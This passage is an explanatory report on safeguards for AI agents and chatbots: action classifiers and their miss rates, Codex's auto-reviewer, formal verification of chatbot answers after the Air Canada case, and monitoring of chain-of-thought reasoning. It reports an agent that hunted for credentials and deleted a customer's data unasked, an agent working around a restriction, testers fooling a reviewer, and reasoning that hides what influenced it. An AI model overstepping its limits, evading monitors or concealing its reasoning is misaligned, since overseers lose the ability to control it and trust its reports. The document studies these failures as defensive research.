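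PocketOS used a different product, so auto mode was not running there. Auto mode has a rule against searching for usable credentials, and it was built partly to stop agents that look for other tokens after a login error. With auto mode, the agent might still have found the token, because reading a file needs no approval. But the deletion was a shell command, so the classifier would have received it along with the user's request, which included nothing about deleting anything.

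### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Acceptable calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through roughly a tenth of the overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic accepts this because people who are interrupted too often go back to working without checks.

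Nine misses in 52 cases give a rate of 17%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% may look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but had interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the next. Anthropic tried rewording the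 classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

LeanGuard avoided this problem by asking the customer to confirm one exact exchange, which a shop can design a screen to do. But users usually consent to a coding task in a short sentence, and somebody has to interpret which actions that consent covers.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

The relevant comparison for many users is with their own approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions with the usual prompts. At one point in each session, the company replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures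 follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so also having them approve every action would have added very little protection.

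Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. But most testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

One reason may be that the testers had nothing of their own at risk, since they worked in an environment built for the study. A developer whose customer data is at stake might read more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The study measured clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's worst errors in March concerned actions that a vague request might or might not cover. Users can judge those actions better than any tester could, because they know what they meant by the request.

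Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the tester study. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

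All of these results come from the company that sells the product, but the 13.6% is hard to dismiss because real users behave much like the testers. By August they were approving 97% of permission prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so people seem to exercise judgement when they are asked rarely and about the whole task. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

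Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information before the agent acts. It now receives a list of any unsaved work a command could discard, and is told whether code would be uploaded to a public or private destination. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as sessions under health-privacy rules, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

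### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking permission. By default, the sandbox has no network access. Codex used to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, these requests go instead to a second Codex agent whose only job is to approve or refuse them (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

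| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, changes outside the project | Actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox or its rules |
| User's messages and agent's tool calls | Included | Included |
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Removed | Included where relevant |
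| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Refusals before the agent must stop | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

The two designs differ most in the evidence they use. Codex's reviewer can read the list that contained "job abc123" and may run its own read-only checks, so it can find out what an action will affect. This access also exposes it to the agent's account of what it is doing and to whatever text the tools returned. Anthropic's tests supported leaving this material out, but they were tests of its own classifier, and nobody has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

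A user can overrule a refusal in Codex, but the approval covers only one attempt at that exact action, which makes it much narrower than a general request such as "clean up the PR". The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users waive the rule.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) breaks down an illustrative 10,000 agent actions at the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

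The reviewer agreed with users on 99.1% of the real requests they had approved. Trębacz and colleagues use this figure to measure how little the reviewer interferes with users' work. It is a weaker measure of whether the reviewer was right, because users approve nearly everything. Some of the 0.9% where the reviewer disagreed may have been actions that the user should have refused.

The reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases of overreach. Claude Code missed 17%, but Anthropic measured that on real cases, which are harder to judge if the user's consent is ambiguous. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

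### Inside the project, and after a miss

Both products let many actions through without review. Suppose a user asks for a fix to one function and the agent also rewrites a settings file in the same project. Claude Code allows the edit because it is inside the project folder, and Codex allows it because it is inside the sandbox. The edit fails the test of action alignment because the user didn't ask for it, but no reviewer looks at it. If someone later notices it among the agent's changes, they can restore the old file with git.

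After the PocketOS incident, Railway made its deletions recoverable in a similar way. Its dashboard had always held a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes that the delay now applies to both. This delay resembles the editing monitors of Ligatti and colleagues, which hold an action and release it later. It requires no judgement about what the user wanted, so it also covers deletions that a classifier wrongly allows, if someone notices within two days. The delay would not have helped if the agent had published the customer data instead of deleting it.

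## Chatbot answers: testing whether they follow from written rules

A company can't take back a chatbot's answer once a customer has acted on it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which contradicted it by excluding requests made "after travel has been completed".

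Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused. The dispute went to a small-claims body in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total it uses, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

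The link in the reply was a justification of sorts, since anyone could follow it and compare the reply with the linked page. Software could have made that comparison before Moffatt saw the reply, and Amazon sells a product for this purpose.

### Translating the fare rule

The product is called Automated Reasoning checks and belongs to Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards from the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. Before deployment, the company uploads its policy document. A language model splits the text into passages and translates each one into variables and logical rules, and the software then merges duplicates. For Air Canada's page, the variables might be:

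| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| completed | True or false | The customer has completed the travel |
| days | Number | Days since the airline issued the ticket |
| eligible | True or false | The customer can get the reduced fare |

The sentence about completed travel then becomes

Rule 1: completed ⇒ ¬eligible

Employees can review the result, much as people reviewed LeanGuard's rules. The software warns them about contradictory rules and unused variables, and it displays each rule in plain English using fixed templates, so no language model can distort it. It also generates scenarios for them to judge. For example, they should mark a scenario as impossible if a customer receives the reduced fare 30 days after completing the trip.

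At runtime, a language model translates each question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then compares them with the rules. With *M* for the rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the conclusion, and ⊨ meaning "logically guarantees", the main findings are:

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The conclusion must be true |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The conclusion must be false |
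| Satisfiable | Neither of the above | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The premises contradict the rules |

Other findings cover text that the model cannot translate, translates inconsistently or finds too long.

The chatbot's reply about customers who had already travelled becomes:

- *P*: completed ∧ days ≤ 90
- *C*: eligible

The solver looks for a case in which Rule 1, the premises and the conclusion are all true. The premises make "completed" true, so Rule 1 makes "eligible" false, but the conclusion requires "eligible" to be true. No such case exists, so the finding is "invalid", and the solver returns Rule 1 as the reason.

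The chatbot had also offered the 90 days to customers who still needed to travel. For them, "completed" is false and Rule 1 has no effect. The finding is "satisfiable", because the sentence on the page only excludes some requests and doesn't define who qualifies. The solver returns one scenario in which the customer gets the fare and one in which the customer does not. If the chatbot had replied that customers who have completed their travel cannot get the reduction, the finding would be "valid".

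Solvers are useful when rules interact, though a rule this short doesn't need one. Bayless and colleagues give the example of a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park. With the 40% senior discount, entry costs $35.75 including a fee and tax, so a chatbot says the pensioner doesn't have enough money. However, the pensioner can buy $15 of credit for $9. Although using credit reduces the discount to 25%, the total still falls to $35.34. The solver found this cheaper combination, while two language models asked to judge the exchange, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both confirmed the chatbot's answer.

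The product reports findings and does not block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The airline's own software would have had to withhold the reply, have the chatbot rewrite it or pass the customer to an employee. (AWS has since applied automated reasoning to agents in a product called Greenlight, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*.)

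### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product's general release but did not define the figure in its title. The closest published measurement is by Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS. They call it soundness:

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers confirmed as valid) / (all decisions)

Their test used 522 questions and answers about policy documents, with 349 correct answers and 173 faulty ones. They made most of the faulty answers mechanically, by removing a condition from a correct answer, reversing it or combining contradictory conditions. For Air Canada, removing a condition could turn "you can get the reduced fare if you apply before you travel" into "you can get the reduced fare". A language model wrote the rules and nobody reviewed them. The results cover 1,566 decisions, three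 for each answer:

| | Confirmed as valid | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 | 1,047 |
| Faulty answers | 13 | 506 | 519 |

The check made 13 wrong confirmations in 1,566 decisions, a soundness of 99.2%. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.7%. It left 84% of the correct answers unconfirmed.

A check that never confirmed anything would have a soundness of 100%. An, Bayless and colleagues, in a later version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they report the share of correct answers confirmed alongside it. They chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. That likelihood also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong in the first place.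 Among faulty answers alone, the miss rate was 2.5%. Among the 176 confirmed answers, 7% were faulty. If an airline withheld everything unconfirmed, its false positive rate would be 84%. (Bayless and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong confirmation, which for a check that blocks answers is a miss.)

Language models acting as judges confirmed more of the correct answers, but also more of the faulty ones. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmed 53.5% of the correct answers and 15.6% of the faulty ones. When three judges had to agree, they confirmed 29.0% of the correct answers and 5.0% of the faulty ones. Amazon's check is therefore the strictest of these options, though its advantage over the three judges is smaller than one might expect from the "99%" figure. The later version of the study had similar results on slightly more data, with soundness of 99.4% and 962 of 1,131 correct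 answers unconfirmed. An and colleagues caution that their artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make.

The chatbot can use the solver's scenarios to revise an unconfirmed answer. For example, if the solver shows that the fare depends on whether the customer has travelled, the chatbot can add that condition. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of confirmed answers from 9% to 46%.

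Repeated revision also creates more chances for a bad answer to pass the check. The test included 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's check had wrongly confirmed an answer to one of them, while three of the four other methods had confirmed answers to all 14.

Reviewing the rules also helps. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised the number of correct answers confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong confirmations from two to none. However, the test had only 18 faulty answers, so the true share of faulty answers wrongly confirmed could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the tests while revising the rules.

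No software could settle some of the problems they found. The policy was unclear about what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. It also stated early that passengers who did not board a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions only later. The language model had translated the no-refund statement as a rule without exceptions, so a correct answer about a passenger denied boarding was labelled "impossible".

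### A proof about the translation

The solver's reasoning is exact, but a language model must first translate both the policy and the answer. If either translation is wrong, the solver's proof is valid for the mistranslated version but may not hold for the original.

Moffatt's own dates show how easily this could happen. The outward flight left on 12 November, Moffatt applied on 17 November, and the return flight was on 18 November. Had Moffatt completed the travel when applying? The phrase on the airline's page allows at least three translations:

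| Translation: no reduction... | Outward ticket | Return ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Once the first flight has left | Refused | Refused |
| On a ticket whose flight is over | Refused | Not ruled out |
| Once the whole trip is over | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

The tribunal didn't have to choose between them, because it based the award on what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A solver would produce a valid proof from whichever translation it received.

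Amazon's check reduces errors in the answer's translation by having three language models translate it independently. With *T*₁, …, *T*ₖ for the translations, the confidence in a claim with premises *P* and conclusion *C* is

conf(*P*, *C*) = |{ *i* : *T*ᵢ ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*P* }| / *k*

which is the share of translations that support the claim without ruling out its premises. The solver makes this comparison, so two differently written formulas still count as agreement if they have the same logical consequences. By default, all three must agree. This lowered the miss rate from 4.2% to 2.5%, but it also halved the share of correct answers confirmed, from 31.7% to 15.6%. Much of the 84% in the earlier table is thus the cost of distrusting the translation. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

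Agreement among the three models on how to translate an answer does not reveal errors in the rules, because all three use the same rules and variables. If the rules mention only the first flight, three perfect translations of an answer about the return ticket will lead to the same wrong finding.

A missing variable can cause a similar problem. In an example from AWS, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find the claim valid. Similarly, if Air Canada's rules had no variable for the customer's relationship to the person who died, the check could confirm an answer that offers the fare for a friend's funeral.

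### Translating there and back

One way to test a formalised rule is to translate it back into English and then into logic again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a solver to compare the two formulas, so no expert has to supply a correct one. If they differ, at least one of the three translations, counting the original formalisation, changed the meaning. A language model then looks for the earliest faulty step, and another model call repairs it.

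Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 227 rules from Texas law (150 on traffic and 77 on wildlife) with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. After repairs, they used a separate language model to measure how far each back-translation had drifted from the original wording. Rules that failed the solver's comparison had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as those that passed. Passing is therefore evidence of a good translation, but the researchers stress that it does not guarantee one.

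For example, suppose the first formula for the fare rule refuses reductions once the first flight has left. The back-translation would read "no reduced fare after the first flight has left", and the second formula would match the first exactly. The solver compares only the two formulas, so it cannot detect that the airline's rule actually says "after travel has been completed". It could also miss a condition left out of the first translation. Comparing the English versions might expose these errors, but that again depends on a language model or a person.

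### Guarantees in one direction

In November 2026, Acar and Goldweber, of AWS, proposed a different approach in *Safe Autoformalization*. Their formula can differ from the intended meaning within limits. For a rule that a company enforces, the formula only has to be sufficient, which means it allows nothing the intended rule forbids. For a rule that someone else relies on, it only has to be necessary, which means it promises no more than the intended rule does.

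The three translations of the fare rule can be ordered by strictness. Call them *A* (no reduction once the first flight has left), *B* (none on a ticket whose flight is over) and *C* (none once the whole trip is over). Any airline that follows *A* also follows *B*, and any that follows *B* also follows *C*. Acar and Goldweber have a solver establish this order. To find a rule to enforce, the search starts with *A*, provided a language model judges it strict enough, and loosens the rule one step at a time:

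1. Moving from *A* to *B* would newly allow a reduction on the unused return ticket after the outward flight. The language model judges whether the airline's policy permits this. Suppose it answers yes, so the search moves to *B*.
2. Moving from *B* to *C* would newly allow a reduction on the used outward ticket while the return flight is still to come. Suppose the model answers no. The search stops, and the airline enforces *B*.

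In symbols, a step from a stricter formula *u* to a looser formula *v* is safe if

(*v* ∧ ¬*u*) ∧ context ⊨ intended rule

so the model judges only the cases that the step adds. If it wrongly answers no, the airline enforces a stricter rule than it needs to, and customers may lose reductions they should get. Only a wrong yes lets a violation through. A second search runs in the other direction to find what others can rely on. If the model could justify neither loosening *A* nor tightening *C*, the gap between them would consist of reductions granted after the first flight but before the end of the trip. Moffatt applied in exactly that period, so the airline would know which question its policy has to answer.

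Acar and Goldweber give a Lean-checked proof that the enforced formula is safe if the language model never wrongly answers yes. Whether it ever does has to be tested. In 20 cases judged by experts, the method always chose a safe formula, while a majority vote among candidate formulas chose an unsafe formula in five cases. When the same model judged each formula as a whole instead of step by step, it also chose an unsafe formula in five cases, and it rejected every candidate in six others. The division into small steps therefore seems to account for most of the method's advantage.

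The language model does make mistakes. In another 152 cases, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a judge model had flagged. The tests used cloud security rules. Airline policies may be harder, since they are often vaguer and have exceptions scattered through the text.

### A verifier that only gives verdicts

The separate verifier that Pitis and colleagues propose skips formal logic altogether. Their Verifier Foundation Model, or VFM, is a small language model with 4 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about a conversation. Each question is a criterion in plain language, such as "Does the reply make clear that customers must apply before they complete their travel?" With *x* for the context, *t* for the text under review and *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ for the criteria, the VFM computes

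(*x*, *t*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) ↦ (*p*ᵢ(yes), *p*ᵢ(no), *p*ᵢ(not applicable)) for each *i*

so each criterion receives its own three probabilities. The correct verdict on Air Canada's reply would be "no", and a reply about baggage should receive "not applicable". The same verdict also covers criteria that apply but that the conversation does not contain enough information to judge. Pitis and colleagues note that an operator can ignore the first kind of case but may want a person to look at the second.

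The VFM is fast because it processes the conversation once and then evaluates all the criteria against the stored result. The criteria cannot influence one another, so adding a rule about baggage does not change the verdict on fares. On a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, it judged 1,000 criteria against a context of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) in 1.81 seconds. An ordinary judge model of the same size would need an estimated 6.8 seconds. Pitis and colleagues estimate that one real deployment, New York City's chatbot for businesses, was subject to more than 2,000 rules.

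Language models also labelled the training set, which has 394,000 examples, each with a context, a text, a criterion and a verdict. Two judge models from different families labelled every example, and a third settled disagreements. To audit the labels, three of the researchers judged 75 examples without seeing the labels. On the 69 examples that could be scored, the labels matched the human majority 88.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the original labels from the model that generated the examples. Roughly one training label in nine may therefore be wrong, although the audit is too small to give a precise rate.

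After further training for each task, the VFM did well against larger models:

| Test | VFM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, regulations seen in training | 88.8% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
| Invented conversations, other regulations | 77.7% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
| Dialogues with about 14 rules each (DynaBench) | 0.885 F1 | Gemma 4 26B: 0.922 |

GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting. F1 combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In the first two tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the conversations and the verdicts counted as correct, and two other models audited them. When three of the researchers judged 75 of these items, at least two disagreed with the verdict on nine of them, even after receiving the conditions under which each regulation applies.

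The results on real conversations are less encouraging. In 50 recorded calls about insurance benefits, the best version reached 87.0% accuracy, but it was trained only on the insurance task, not on the general training set. Even the best verifier approved about a fifth of the real violations, mostly with high confidence. An airline that sent only the uncertain verdicts to an employee therefore wouldn't catch many of them. Without the additional training, a variant of the VFM scored 45.6%, below the 47.5% that always answering "yes" would score.

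The VFM also needs someone to translate each policy into separate questions with clear answers. Gemma's F1 on DynaBench fell from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 with the translated questions, so the translation probably lost some of the meaning. Splitting up the rules is a particular problem for policies like Ryanair's, where an exception in one place changes the effect of a rule in another. The VFM evaluates each question separately and does not model such dependencies.

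The VFM also gives no reasons for its verdicts. A "no" identifies the criterion, but a reviewer has to judge the reply afresh. When Amazon's check returns "invalid", a third party can use the formulas to derive the finding again with a different solver. If the formulas are wrong, an employee can find and correct the faulty rule. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) found the same weakness in a language model asked to judge computer programs, which left nothing that a programmer could check. The model gave a verdict on all 206 programs and was wrong on 58, including 56 correct programs that it rejected.

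Pitis and colleagues recommend using the VFM to monitor replies and refer doubtful cases, not to block replies on its own. It worked well in that role on DynaBench. In every dialogue with a violation, the broken rule was among the three that the VFM rated most suspicious. When the larger Gemma model then checked only those three, F1 rose to 0.946, higher than either model achieved alone.

An airline could use a solver for the few rules that decide who gets money and the VFM for everything else, although it would still have to decide which combination of verdicts permits a reply. The VFM can also evaluate requirements that have no useful translation into logic. For example, an airline could reasonably require a chatbot that answers questions about bereavement fares to acknowledge the customer's loss, but a solver cannot determine from the fare rules whether a reply does so.

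## A model's own account of why it acted

Air Canada's fare rule was on a web page, so software could have compared the chatbot's reply with it. For many of an agent's actions, there is no such written rule to compare them with. When a coding agent deletes a file, the only stated reason may be in the text the model wrote while working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Models write this text before they answer or act because working in steps often gives better results. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm might write that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm and then add the three sides to get 30 cm.

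A chain of thought is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because it comes before the action and can influence it. It can still be incomplete or wrong about what led to the action.

### Plausible and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, show the difference by adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. A model may then write the same steps as before, answer 32 cm and never mention the hint. A reader would think the model had made a small addition error, when it had copied the number from the hint.

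They set four conditions for a faithful account:

| Condition | Requirement | How the triangle answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step matters to the answer | Reversing a step leaves the answer unchanged |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated steps | The model takes 32 cm from the hint |
| Completeness | The account includes every critical cause | The steps do not mention the hint |
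| Soundness | The steps follow correct reasoning | The model gives the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm |

They apply the last condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately. A complete account has to include the causes that mattered, but not every internal computation.

A model can give a correct answer but an unfaithful account of how it reached it. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined exact calculation with a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

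### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses chains of thought to oversee the coding agents that its own staff work with. These agents can access some company systems, including the code behind certain safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the process as OpenAI disclosed it in March 2026:

1. An agent finishes a session.
2. Within 30 minutes, a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the full record: all messages, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their outputs.
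3. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level.
4. Safety and security staff investigate the cases it flags. They do not routinely read the rest, which OpenAI presents as a protection for privacy.

This monitor reports but does not enforce, because it reviews each session after it ends. OpenAI says faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect. Its Auto-review product already checks some actions in advance, but without using the agent's hidden reasoning.

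In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. After one alert, OpenAI reworded instructions that had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

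The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret because OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work. Such runs could be very rare, or the monitor could seldom recognise them. With ten such runs, the chance of no alerts would be about 0.1% if the monitor had a 50% chance of recognising each one, and 35% if it had a 10% chance.

Tarre also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, plus others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence about incidents that people notice, but little evidence about those that both people and the monitor overlook, which matter for the miss rate. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test is easier than real work in several respects. Just under 0.1% of the traffic is outside the monitor's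 coverage, which could still be tens of thousands of runs out of tens of millions.

### The hint test

A monitor that reads chains of thought depends on how much they reveal. Researchers usually measure this with hints, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. Give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
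3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

The test compares two runs of the same question, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot apply it. For the same reason, the monitor cannot check the library's rule of equal treatment. Testers can estimate before deployment how often a model's account leaves out an influence, but that rate does not show whether the account of a particular run left one out.

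In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint also made a large difference:

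| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

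The models acknowledged hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that involved social pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for security monitoring, but less so for checking whether a model simply agreed with an authority.

These figures depend partly on how each test was designed and scored, so they do not show that models became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two scoring methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

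Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, but users miss the information in both cases.

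### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an omission as a falsehood. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any account of it in words must leave things out. Reasoning that does not mention the hint may still have helped produce the answer.

To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also had models attempt the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the probability that Google's Gemma 3 4B would mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. The other two models stayed below 50%. For hints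 in metadata or visual marks, more attempts hardly raised the probability of a mention for any model.

The objection refutes the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration, but it is less help to a monitor, which reads only the one chain that accompanied the action. If every attempt had the same independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts, yet a monitor reading a single attempt would still miss the hint's influence 87% of the time. If the account omits what the monitor is looking for, it makes no difference whether the account is false or only incomplete.

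### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested hints placed in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They ran the tests in August 2026 on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hint reveals something about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

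They looked for a stricter kind of disclosure than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to it. With *F* for the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* for the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share of undisclosed tailoring is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *V*)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning discloses this in 60% of them, *U* is 20%.

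All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. *U* was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. In some of these cases, the answer may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

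Instructions did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed largely because the models got worse at disclosing cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

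### A less complete guide

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor chains of thought but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Later evidence supports this warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the institute, reports that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

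OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change partly to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out the steps, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Later training can also give models more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

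The March figures may therefore not apply to newer agents. OpenAI's tests found that the reasoning of its later model GPT-6 Astra contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

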